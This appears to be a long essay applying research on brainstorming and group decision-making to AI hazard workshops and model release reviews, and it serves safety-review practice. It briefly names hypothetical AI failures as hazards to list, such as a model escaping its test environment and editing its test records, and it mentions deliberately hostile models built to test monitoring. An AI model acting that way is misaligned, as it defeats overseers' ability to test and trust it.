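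Training also increased the number of ideas in Blomstrom's *The Effects of Training on Brainstorming*, which compared 68 groups, some of which had about 7 or 15 minutes of instruction first. The longer session helped the talking groups more than the short one, but nominal groups still listed the most ideas, and training did not change the quality of ideas. Blomstrom also describes a 1996 experiment by Oxley, Dzindolet and Paulus in which nominal groups and groups with highly trained facilitators both produced more ideas than the other talking groups. In the last 15 to 20 minutes, the groups with highly trained facilitators outproduced every other condition. A developer that insists on a spoken workshop should probably spend its money on a highly trained facilitator.

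In electronic brainstorming, members type at the same time and read one another's ideas on a screen, so nobody has to wait to speak. *Electronic Brainstorming*, a review, found only weak evidence that it beats separate work. According to *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, large groups show clear gains over both separate work and spoken meetings, but small groups would do as well or better with separate lists. On this evidence, a shared document suits collecting hazards from a whole company but has no benefit in a workshop of six people.

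Reading other people's ideas can also narrow one's own. The Psychologist reports experiments in which people who saw many typical ideas went on to produce less novel ones in fewer categories, although their total hardly changed. A break seemed to help. Among people who had seen such ideas in the first half of a session, those who then did an unrelated task for five minutes produced 86% more ideas in the second half than those who kept going, and covered 57% more categories. A list of last year's hazards is a set of typical ideas, so it would be better to hand it out after people have written their own than at the start of a workshop.

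The arrangement closest to what a developer could use is a hybrid, in which people work alone and then meet. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, had 44 students invent products for student customers. Every student did both kinds of session. In one, groups of four talked for 30 minutes. In the other, students worked alone for 10 minutes and then in groups of four for 20. The hybrid sessions produced about three times as many ideas. The average idea was also better, by 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of business value and 0.35 on a scale of willingness to buy, and the advantage was larger among each group's top five.

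These students had practised brainstorming in a design course, so inexperience can't explain the talking groups' poorer results. However, *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, described an earlier version of the study in which teams that talked throughout came up with better top ideas than hybrid groups given the same time. The published version found the opposite. The finding that hybrid groups list more ideas deserves more trust than the finding about the best ideas, because it agrees with thirty years of other experiments.

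Osborn's fourth rule, to build on what others have said, did badly in the same experiment. Three judges sorted each idea by features such as the type of product and its main benefit, then counted how many it shared with the idea just before it. Ideas that shared more features with their predecessor were worse on average. But a hazard workshop may need to build on ideas in another way, by combining them. *The much maligned group brainstorm can aid the process of combining ideas* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study by Nicholas Kohn and colleagues in which groups were better than individuals at combining ideas from an existing list. Some of the worst failures of an AI model would be combinations, such as a model that can both break out of its test environment and edit the records of its tests. So the group could use the meeting after the silent listing to pair items from the merged list instead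 of coming up with new ones.

### Choosing from the list

Osborn argued that more ideas mean more good ones, and the evidence supports this well. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the number and the quality of ideas across 69 groups. But a group also has to recognize which of its ideas are good.

*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) reports an experiment from Rietzschel's thesis in which 138 Amsterdam students listed ways to improve their psychology course and then chose the best. They worked in groups of three that either talked throughout or were nominal groups, whose members worked alone throughout. A rater who did not know which groups had talked scored every idea for originality and feasibility, and ideas above average on both counted as good. Nominal groups produced 57 ideas, 13 of them good, while talking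 groups produced 27, 4 of them good.

The advantage disappeared when people selected from their ideas. Whether they chose alone or together, the ideas they selected were no better than the average of those they had generated. Groups with more good ideas on the list did not select better ones (correlations of 0.02 for originality and 0.09 for feasibility). Members of the talking groups were nevertheless more satisfied with how they had chosen and with what they had picked, so a workshop organiser will learn very little from feedback forms about the quality of the selections.

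Other experiments had more encouraging results. Rietzschel describes one by Putman and Paulus in which people who listed ideas alone and then met to choose five picked more original ideas than groups that talked from the start. In a similar experiment by Faure, the two kinds of group chose equally well.

A hazard workshop can easily avoid part of this problem by keeping every item, since a list of forty fits on a page. The findings are more of a concern later, when someone decides which hazards get a test or a safeguard. According to *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), people tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. A safety review with the same tendency would fund tests for familiar hazards and dismiss the others as far-fetched, although the purpose of the silent listing was to find unusual hazards.

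The people who listed the hazards may also be the wrong people to rank them. Girotra and colleagues compared each group's ranking of its own ideas with outside judges' ratings, and the correlation was below 0.2 in the best case. Rankings that individuals made before meeting agreed with the judges better than the group rankings did. A developer could therefore collect private ratings from colleagues who were not in the workshop. The study used at least 20 raters for each idea, though, and few developers have 20 people with the knowledge and clearance to rate a biology hazard.

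A group that talks may also list more slowly if it receives the instructions for listing and choosing together. All of Rietzschel's groups knew from the start that they would do both, but some received the instructions as one task, while others received the instructions for choosing only after they had finished listing. Talking groups produced 0.8 ideas a minute with the combined instructions and 1.3 with separate ones. Their totals were about the same because the one-task groups spent longer listing, without the 30-minute limit the other groups had. People working alone did not slow down when the instructions were combined.

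### How much of the ground a list covers

Brainstorming experiments count ideas, but a hazard workshop needs to know what share of the real hazards it has found. A little probability helps here. Suppose that there are 40 hazards to find, and that each of six people working alone has a 15% chance of thinking of any particular one. All six miss a given hazard with probability 0.85⁶, or about 0.38, so at least one of them finds it with probability 0.62. Across 40 hazards, the group should find about 25. In general:

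expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of people, p is the chance that one person thinks of a given hazard, and the sum runs over all hazards. Each hazard may have its own p.

If talking cuts p from 0.15 to 0.10, because people wait their turn or keep quiet, the same six people find about 19 hazards instead of 25. A talking group would need nine or ten members to find 25. A drop to 0.10 is a mild assumption, since p would have to fall to about 0.06 to halve the list, as happened in many of the brainstorming experiments.

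Some hazards are much harder to think of than others. If the average stays at 0.15, but 20 of the hazards are obvious, with p = 0.25, and 20 are obscure, with p = 0.05, the six people now find about 22, and roughly 15 of the 18 they miss are obscure. Adding more people of the same kind helps slowly, because at p = 0.05 even twelve people would miss more than half of the obscure hazards.

Varying the team's expertise improves coverage faster. Suppose that for each hazard, one specialist has a 60% chance of thinking of it and the other five members each have a 6% chance. The average is still 15%, but the chance that everybody misses the hazard falls to 0.4 × 0.94⁵, or 0.29, and the group finds about 28 of the 40. For a fixed average, the chance that everybody misses a hazard is always highest when all members are equally likely to spot it. This arithmetic supports putting a virologist, a fraud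 investigator and a network engineer on one red team, provided that each of them writes a list.

The formula also assumes that people think independently. If the first speaker mentions bioweapons and the next five stay on that subject, their six lists will be nearly the same. If all six people think of exactly the same hazards, the group finds only 6 of the 40.

### Estimating what everybody missed

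Nobody knows the true number of hazards, but two independent lists make it possible to estimate it. Suppose that one reviewer lists 18 hazards, another lists 15, and 9 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's hazards. If those 18 are a fair sample, the second reviewer finds about half of all hazards, and since that half is 15, there are about 30 in all:

estimated total = 18 × 15 ÷ 9 = 30

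The merged list has 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 items, so about six of the estimated 30 are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after review.

If the two reviewers instead compare notes over lunch first, their lists may still have 18 and 15 items, but with 13 on both. The estimated total falls to 18 × 15 ÷ 13, or about 21, and the merged list has 20 items. The review seems nearly finished, but only because discussion made the lists overlap more. There are as many hazards as before, and the reviewers have found fewer of them.

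The estimate can mislead even without the lunch. Obvious hazards tend to turn up on both lists, which raises the overlap and makes the total look too small. Two specialists who cover different ground will share fewer items, so the total will look too large. If only 3 items overlapped, for example, the estimate would be 90. With numbers this small, chance could easily shift the estimate by four in either direction, so a review board shouldn't report that exactly six hazards remain. But if two people with similar backgrounds worked separately and their lists hardly overlap, the board has good reason not to close the list yet.

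Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people listed uses for an object. Those who believed each member had a different object produced more ideas than those who thought everyone had the same one. People try harder when nobody else can do their part. This is a reason to give each red-teamer a separate area, but then the lists can't overlap, and without overlap nobody can estimate what the group missed. A reasonable compromise is to assign two people to each area and keep their lists apart until both have finished.

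### From brainstorming to hazards

None of these experiments asked people to list hazards, and most gave them about a quarter of an hour on a subject they already knew something about, whereas a hazard workshop may follow days of reading. The closest experiment is probably *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence* (2004), in which people tried to work out a hidden rule by brainstorming possibilities as evidence came in. Nominal groups of four again produced more ideas than face-to-face groups. The task resembles hazard identification in one important way, because a hypothesis about how a model might fail also has to fit what people know about the model.

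Industrial practice offers some reasons for doubt. Chemical engineers list hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a small team goes through the plans of a plant section by section and asks set questions about each one, such as what would happen if a pipe had no flow, too much flow, or reversed flow. The members then discuss causes and consequences. Blocking should matter less here, because each question is narrow and a member may have only one or two answers to remember while a colleague finishes speaking. Spotting a hazard may also require combining what two people know. For example, an engineer may know that a valve tends to stick, while the plant operator knows that the alarm on that line is off, so neither would list the possible accident when working alone.

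In software inspection, reviewers usually read the program alone and then bring their lists of faults to a meeting, which is roughly the hybrid that Girotra and colleagues tested. But the popularity of either method is weak evidence of what the meeting adds. Brainstorming was popular too, and we cannot tell from a plant's ten years of safe operation which hazards a different format would have caught.

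Sutton and Hargadon raised a broader objection in 1996, after studying brainstorming at the design firm IDEO. As Girotra and colleagues summarise it, differences between laboratory problems and real ones may explain why firms keep using a method that fails in experiments. This is probably partly right. But the objection is stronger for the meeting as a whole than for its opening minutes, because a firm can start with silent writing and still keep whatever else it values about the meeting.

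In Diehl and Stroebe's first brainstorming experiment, two assistants agreed on 99.64% of their decisions about whether a pair of ideas was the same idea. But 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, so at that rate the assistants would still disagree about roughly 18 pairs. Hazards may be harder to count than brainstormed ideas, because it is harder to tell whether "helps a novice grow a virus" and "fixes failed cell cultures" are one item or two. Merging duplicates determines both the length of the list and the overlap between reviewers, so the person who does it should keep the original wordings.

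Experts may inhibit one another in ways that students rarely do. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, who told members of some groups that everyone else in the group had brainstormed before. These groups produced the fewest ideas, groups told that one unnamed member was experienced produced more, and groups told nothing produced the most. Members who thought they were among experts also reported feeling more inhibited. A red-team workshop that opens with an hour of introductions and credentials gives participants the same impression, so the introductions could wait until people have handed in their lists.

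AI developers are unusually well placed to find out how much of this carries over, because they can make models with known faults. OpenAI already has red-teamers train deliberately hostile models to test its monitoring. A developer could plant 40 faults in a model and give it to two sets of testers with the same mix of specialists and the same number of hours. One set would talk from the start, and the other would work alone first. The developer could then count how many of the 40 each set found. A review of a real model can't show what share of the faults testers found, because the total is unknown.

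## Getting unshared information into the discussion

Once the list of hazards is finished, reviewers have the harder job of judging how much each one matters for the model under review. The evidence is usually spread among several people. For example, one tester may be the only person who knows that a safety filter was off during half of an evaluation. Psychologists call such a fact unshared information, and they call a fact that every member knows before the meeting shared information. Groups spend most of their discussions on shared information.

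### The student election

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students at Miami University to act as a political caucus and choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, such as his grades, hobbies and views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had already rated the items as good, neutral or bad. Candidate A had the most good ones, so someone who read all three profiles should have preferred him.

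Working alone, the students read descriptions of the candidates, privately noted which one they preferred, and handed the descriptions back. They then met in groups of four. In 18 groups every member had read everything, while in another 21 each member had read only the selection below.

| Good / neutral / bad items | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete profile | 8 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 4 |
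| What one member read | 2 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

Every member of these 21 groups knew all four of A's bad items but only two of his good ones, and each member knew a different two. Together the four members had the complete profiles. This was therefore a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members separately know. The instructions told the students that other members might have different information.

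Stasser and Titus also ran 18 groups in which two members' sheets favoured B and the other two members' sheets favoured C. They expected the disagreement to make people examine the evidence more closely. One of these groups never reached a decision.

Of the groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information that reached a decision. The groups whose members disagreed about B and C did no better than the others (12% against 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Discussion also moved people toward the wrong choice. In the 21 groups whose sheets all favoured B, 61% of members preferred him beforehand and 75% afterwards.

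All seven of the divided groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred him from the start. Across the whole experiment, 43 of the 47 groups that began with one candidate ahead chose that candidate. A vote before the discussion would have given nearly the same results.

### How a fact gets mentioned

A meeting never covers everything its members know. Stasser and Titus argue that a fact is more likely to come up if many members know it. Members are also more likely to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, partly because people in a debate expect one another to argue for a side.

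The advantage of shared facts follows from the same arithmetic as the coverage of hazard lists, with facts in place of hazards. If n members hold a fact, and each independently has probability p of remembering and mentioning it, then:

chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Stasser and Titus described the effect in words, and *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, gives the formula for a group of four. If each member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they hold, a fact that all four hold comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member holds.

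In the student election, such a group would hear on average three of A's four bad items (4 × 0.76) but only 2.4 of his eight good ones (8 × 0.3). It would hear three of B's four good items and 1.2 of his four bad ones. B would look much better than A, even though nobody argued unfairly or withheld anything on purpose.

| Chance that a member mentions a fact (p) | Shared by all four | Unshared | Gap in percentage points |
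|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 10% | 24 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 30% | 46 |
| 0.6 | 97% | 60% | 37 |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 90% | 10 |

The gap between how often shared and unshared facts come up widens at first as members mention more of what they know, and closes only when everyone mentions nearly everything. A larger group doesn't close it either. If each of eight members still has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact they all know comes up 94% of the time, while a fact only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time, and probably less because each person has less time to speak.

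Real discussions don't follow the formula exactly, because one remark reminds a colleague of another, and someone who knows an alarming fact will probably try harder to mention it than someone who knows a candidate's hobby. The formula describes what to expect when nobody makes a special effort to bring out the unshared facts.

### Do groups that pool more decide better?

*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 after corrections for unreliable measurement. The correlation was 0.50 in studies that measured how much unshared information came up, and 0.32 in studies that measured how widely and openly members talked. This distinction matters for a review board because its members can be friendly and talk a lot without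 raising much new information.

Groups also strongly tended to spend more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones. The correlation across 23 studies was 0.69, where a figure near zero would mean no such tendency. It was 0.86 in studies whose tasks had no demonstrably right answer. Release decisions also lack a demonstrably right answer, though only four studies tested tasks of this kind.

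Teams shared more information when their members were similar and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. A biologist, a security engineer and a policy lawyer are therefore likely to exchange fewer facts than three biologists would, even though they have more to gain from doing so.

Another meta-analysis, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), covered 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with information coverage, meaning how much of the unshared information came up at all. Its correlation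 with discussion focus, meaning how much of the discussion was about unshared information, was only 0.25.

Suppose that a board has ten unshared facts. If it mentions nine of them once each during a long conversation about the published test scores, it has high coverage and low focus. If it spends most of an hour on three of them, it has low coverage and high focus. The first board would probably decide better, so the chair should pay more attention to whether each fact has come out than to how the time is divided. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) supports this. In its experiment, groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award, and only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision.

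Another meta-analysis, of 45 effects from 20 publications, found that groups discussed more shared than unshared information, but the difference was smaller than the researchers expected. It was smaller when groups had few options to choose from, when they had less than 30 minutes, and in hidden-profile tasks compared with tasks where the options were equally attractive. The last result would be odd if biased discussion were the main reason groups fail at hidden profiles, which suggests that something else contributes too.

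### When the facts come out and change nothing

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested individuals instead of groups in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Participants read partial information about some job candidates, then read the record of a discussion that included every fact, and chose a candidate alone. Most of those whose initial information was misleading still missed the best candidate. They rated facts that fitted their early preference as higher quality than facts that contradicted it.

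People may do this without being stubborn. They tend to accept facts that fit what they believe and examine those that don't, and close examination usually turns up some weakness. A reviewer who already thinks a model is safe may read a reassuring test result in ten seconds and spend ten minutes looking for flaws in a worrying one.

In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) measured how much an early preference harms the final decision. Students had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship, using three short lists of facts. Some read one list, chose a candidate, and then received the other two lists and as much time as they wanted. Of these students, 25% ended up with the best candidate, compared with 78% of those who received the same three lists at once and made no early choice.

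The experiment also had real groups of three, in which each member read one list and chose a candidate before the discussion. One group out of 15 found the best candidate. Faulmüller and colleagues then calculated how well such groups would have done if they had pooled everything perfectly, so that each member had the 25% chance of people who made an early choice and then saw all the lists:

- If the majority decides, at least two of the three must be right, which happens with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 16%.
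- If one correct member always persuades the others, the probability is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%.

Even a group whose members shared all their information and were fully open to one another's conclusions would therefore fail about four times in ten. These figures are rough because one condition had 16 people and the other had 18. The students who chose early also saw their first list under the heading "your information", which may have made them trust it more.

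Being in the majority seems to make people more biased towards their own preference when they evaluate unshared facts (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*).

Memory is another obstacle. Lightle and colleagues repeated the student election with 24 students, paying them a dollar for every good rating of the candidate their group chose, less 50 cents for every bad one. Only 2 of 18 groups chose the best candidate when members handed in their fact sheets before the meeting, compared with all 12 groups when members kept them. Without the sheets, students remembered about a third of what they had read. The researchers calculate that students would have needed to remember 58% to have a better than even chance of choosing the best candidate, assuming everyone reported all they remembered without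 bias.

They then cut each profile from 16 items to seven. Students now remembered 85% of the items correctly, which should have let 78% of the groups succeed, but only 35% did, about the rate expected from guessing. The groups had shared their facts, filling in most of a checklist, and 93% of them chose the candidate who looked best on it or tied for best.

But the checklists contained mistakes. When a student misremembered a shared fact, someone else usually remembered it correctly, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such errors. Nobody could correct an error in an unshared fact. Lightle and colleagues estimate that 67% of groups would have found the best candidate if they had corrected both kinds of error at the same rate.

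Lightle's students got past an early preference every time they had their sheets, while most of the students in Faulmüller's experiment couldn't do so even with complete lists. The most likely reason is that the two groups saw different kinds of facts. Lightle's students saw only ratings worth a fixed sum, which can't be explained away. Faulmüller's read descriptions, such as that a candidate allows no interruptions in his lectures, which a reader who likes him can attribute to high standards. Lightle's students had also practised for three rounds before they were allowed to keep the sheets. Evidence about an AI model is far more like these descriptions than like ratings worth a fixed sum, so a review board should expect early preferences to matter.

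### Trying the remedies

Nicholson and colleagues sort the remedies that researchers have tested by whether they improved the exchange of information, the decision, both or neither. In an experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), groups exchanged information better and made better decisions when members were told who knew about which topic. This takes almost no effort, since the chair could open a review by saying that one member ran the biology tests, another has read the red team's transcripts, and a third knows which customers will get the model first.

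The experiments on listing hazards suggested delaying introductions until people had handed in their lists, because talk of credentials inhibits them. Those lists are finished by the time of a risk review, so this reason for delay no longer applies. Introductions also needn't mention seniority, since they help the group by showing which evidence each person has seen.

Acquaintance among members may also help bring out unshared information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the right suspect in a case. When every member had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When members held critical clues that the others lacked, groups with at least two acquaintances did best. The acquaintances pooled their information, while the strangers mostly combined their opinions. Because outside experts start a workshop as strangers,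 the organiser probably has to ask them directly for what only they know.

However, someone announced as the expert can still get facts wrong. Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication of effort, because a second person who has looked at the same material can catch a mistake. Assigning two testers to each area would provide this overlap and also help to estimate how many hazards are missing from a list.

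Groups can also wait to share their preferences until they have gone through the facts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* found across four experiments that people who learned their fellow members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. Nicholson and colleagues report one comparison in which 61% of people who didn't know the others' preferences solved the hidden profile, versus 28% of those given invented preferences, even when one of the invented preferences was for the right answer.

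*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the last of the four experiments, which used 60 real groups of three. Of the groups that had to exchange facts before preferences, 40% found the best candidate, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences. This simple rule produced a large gain, though most groups that followed it still failed. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with people stating their preferences.

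The rule seems to conflict with the good advice to have people write down their judgements before a meeting so that a senior colleague can't sway them. Private notes avoid the harm that Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found because nobody else sees them. But the students in Faulmüller's experiment also chose privately, and choosing after seeing only 27 of the 45 facts was enough to mislead most of them. A board can get both benefits if members first submit their facts, then all read the merged facts, then each write down a judgement, and only then discuss it. Reviewers will form some opinion as they collect their own evidence, but nobody has to ask them for it at that stage.

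Ranking all the options improved both information sharing and decisions in an experiment by Hollingshead (1996). A group that only has to pick one option can stop once that option has enough support, but ranking requires it to discuss every option. A release review board could rank full release, release to a few vetted customers, a month of further tests, and no release, instead of answering the usual yes-or-no question. Facts that don't bear on a yes-or-no decision, such as which customers have their own monitoring, then become relevant.

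Planning when to review the less popular options also helps. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2015) in which some groups committed to reviewing all the advantages of the options they did not prefer. Other groups also made an "if-then" plan to do this just before the final decision, and they did better. A board could add an agenda item to go through every reason to delay before it votes.

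All 12 of Lightle's groups succeeded when members had their written fact sheets in front of them. But the sheets had to be accurate. Groups that filled in checklists from memory did no better than chance, so members should bring the log, transcript or test record itself. Faulmüller and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment in which people who listed and structured the facts as they read a discussion solved a hidden profile more often than people who only read it.

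A merged list that shows each fact once also gives a fact known to one person as much space as a fact known to eight. In a meeting, by contrast, members confirm and repeat the facts they share, and research that Faulmüller and colleagues cite suggests that people find a fact more accurate and relevant when others say they know it too.

Groups seem to lose little by exchanging information in writing. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups communicating by computer were as good as face-to-face groups at sharing unshared information and making decisions. It also cites a review by Curşeu and others, which found that virtual teams can be better at sharing information but have trouble using it.

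Longer discussion is the remedy with the least support, though most people would try it first. The meta-analysis of 45 effects found the smallest bias in discussions of under half an hour. In an experiment with groups of four and eight people, longer discussions did not make accurate decisions more likely. This may be because, under the sampling formula, extra time raises the chance that any given fact comes up, but shared facts benefit first. Unshared facts catch up only when members have mentioned nearly everything. An extra hour is therefore more useful if the chair spends it asking each person in turn for anything the others may not know.

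Some plausible measures have not been shown to improve group decisions. In a 1998 experiment by Stewart, Billings and Stasser, making a group accountable to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision. Developers might remember this when they count on a board of directors or a regulator to keep reviewers careful. Training members to be vigilant about information brought out more of it, but Nicholson and colleagues list no improvement in decisions. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues assigned each member to argue for one candidate, which also brought out more facts without improving decisions. Real disagreement has a better record, as discussed below.

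### Doctors and other professionals

Most of these experiments used students who had learned about the problem only minutes earlier. There is less evidence about professionals, and the best of it comes from medicine. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on how pediatric heart specialists make decisions together, cites a study of clinical teams who met face to face. The teams were significantly more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when a case contained a hidden profile than when it didn't. Their training and experience did not prevent this, even though they routinely exchange findings about patients.

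Clinical competency committees, standing groups of senior doctors who decide whether trainees are making enough progress, are a closer match to a review board because they rely largely on other people's reports. *How do small groups make decisions?*, a theoretical article on these committees, argues that a group's knowledge of which member knows what can affect how well it shares and discusses information. This fits the laboratory results, but the article applies those results and doesn't test them separately. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with people who review AI models. A developer could easily do so by writing up an old release decision, changing the details and dividing the facts among its staff.

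### Is a release review a hidden profile?

Hidden profiles are hard to produce by accident. Stasser and Titus had to choose what each student read so that every member's share was misleading in the same way. They describe other ways to divide the facts, and in most of them each member's share supports roughly the same conclusion as the full set. Members would then prefer the best option from the start, and the group could find it by voting. If facts are usually divided that way in real organisations, the 18% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary meetings.

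Lightle and colleagues think that much of the failure comes from the structure of the problem, because the facts that nobody can check are the ones that favour the right answer. In their view, the experiments are weaker evidence that people discuss things badly than psychologists have supposed. Also, A was the best candidate only in a limited sense, since Stasser and Titus call an option best if most of the facts available to the group support it. In a real decision, the group may have missed something that matters more.

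These objections are good reasons not to treat 18% as a forecast, but weaker reasons to ignore the research. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that information sharing also correlated with better performance in tasks without a hidden profile, at about 0.36, compared with 0.53 for hidden profiles that had a demonstrably right answer. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch argue that the lessons apply to group decisions in general.

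If every reviewer's facts support the same verdict, the company could collect votes by email and lose nothing. The experiments therefore test groups in the cases where meeting could help most.

Several features would make a release review resemble a hidden profile. Everybody reads the same report, which on balance favours release. Different people hold the facts against release, and each fact looks too small on its own to put in the report. Members also arrive with a view, perhaps because they already know the launch date.

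In a hypothetical case, four reviewers have all read that a model scored below the danger threshold on three biology tests, that its filter stopped 96% of attacks, and that a rival has sold a similar model for months without trouble. One reviewer also knows that the tests used an older version of the model. Another knows that the red team attacked the filter only in English. The third, who works in sales engineering, knows that the first large customer plans to connect the model to laboratory equipment, and the fourth knows that the model ran out of time on the longest biology tasks.

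Each of the four reviewers has the same three reasons to release the model and a different small reservation, and would probably vote for release. Together, the four reservations undermine two of the three reasons and increase the potential harm of a wrong decision. If each reviewer independently mentions their reservation with probability 0.3, all four come up in less than 1% of meetings (0.3⁴), and none come up in about a quarter of meetings (0.7⁴).

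In the laboratory, one fact counts for about as much as another, but in a real review a single fact, such as that the tests ran on the wrong model, could settle the matter. Reviewers can also check most unshared facts against the logs, which Lightle's students couldn't do. But those students earned money together, while reviewers' careers and launch dates may give them conflicting interests. Faulmüller and colleagues cite an experiment by Toma and Butera (2009) in which people who competed with one another were more reluctant to give up their first preference than people who cooperated.

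A developer can check how often its own reviews fit the pattern. It could ask reviewers to submit their facts in writing before each meeting, then have a colleague from outside the board read them all and write down a verdict without hearing the discussion. If the colleague's verdict is often more cautious than the board's, and the minutes leave out many of the facts that only one reviewer submitted, the reviewers are not sharing enough of what they know. If the minutes contain all the facts and the verdicts still differ, the reviewers are hearing the evidence and discounting it, and a longer list of facts will not help.

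## Assigned critics and genuine dissenters

Reviewers who have heard every fact may still discount the ones that count against the option they favour. Disagreement within the group might correct this. A developer can create it by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the leading view regardless of personal belief, or by including genuine dissenters, who hold a different view.

### How disagreement changes a discussion

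A group whose members all prefer the same option may agree before anyone has mentioned much evidence. If one member prefers something else, the group takes longer to agree, and more facts come out during the argument. Disagreement may also make people fairer to facts that don't fit their view. The psychologists Serge Moscovici and Charlan Nemeth both proposed that people who encounter a minority view start checking the evidence for their own view. Nemeth added that they consider options neither side has put forward.

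Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, gave groups of three a hidden profile about three candidates for a professorship. No group whose members all initially preferred the same candidate chose the best one, and only 5% of groups that split two against one did. When all three members preferred different candidates, half the groups succeeded. But one member of each of those groups must have preferred the best candidate from the start, so their higher success rate may only mean that it helps to have one person who is right.

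Largely the same researchers separated the two explanations by adding a fourth candidate. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Most students saw only six of the ten facts about each candidate, so the best seemed to have three good points and three bad, and each of the others four good and two bad. The students privately noted their preferences and handed in their sheets, and the experimenters then formed groups based on those preferences.

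| Group of three | Chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred the best applicant | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best applicant | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

So disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong, but the evidence for this is thin. With one more success among the like-minded groups, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence that groups gained from having a member who was right is much stronger, but the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who preferred the best applicant. In a pretest, only 9 of 83 students picked that applicant from a misleading sheet, and people who do so may also be better judges or more stubborn arguers than the rest.

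The researchers filmed the discussions. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while like-minded groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Groups that disagreed were also less one-sided. They scored 0.54, compared with 0.65 for like-minded groups, on a scale where 0.5 means that members repeat welcome and unwelcome facts equally often and 1 means that they repeat only welcome ones. One like-minded group compared preferences, found that everyone agreed, and stopped without mentioning any facts.

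Statistically, the extra discussion explained more of the gain than the reduced bias did. But extra discussion can't be the whole explanation, because groups in several other hidden-profile experiments discussed more and decided no better. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch later proposed that a group needs both more intense and less biased discussion, and that members must weigh the facts in the same way as well as exchange them.

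Members who were right but outnumbered two to one prevailed surprisingly often. Their candidate would never have won a majority vote, and would have won a third of the time if each member's preference had been equally likely to prevail. The researchers think that facts raised in discussion let the group recognise the right answer, although no single member could have proved it beforehand. This is encouraging for an outnumbered reviewer, but the instructions told these groups that one applicant was clearly the best, and a review board has no such assurance about its options.

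Disagreement may have made no difference in the student election because there was too little of it. At most 15 of 57 groups had the preferences that Stasser and Titus intended.

### When somebody has to play the critic

A board whose members all agree can still ask one of them to object. Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real dissent, and describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum, and the other members' messages were scripted. In some groups, a scripted member argued for a high sum, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. She used the same arguments in both cases.

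Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a genuine dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

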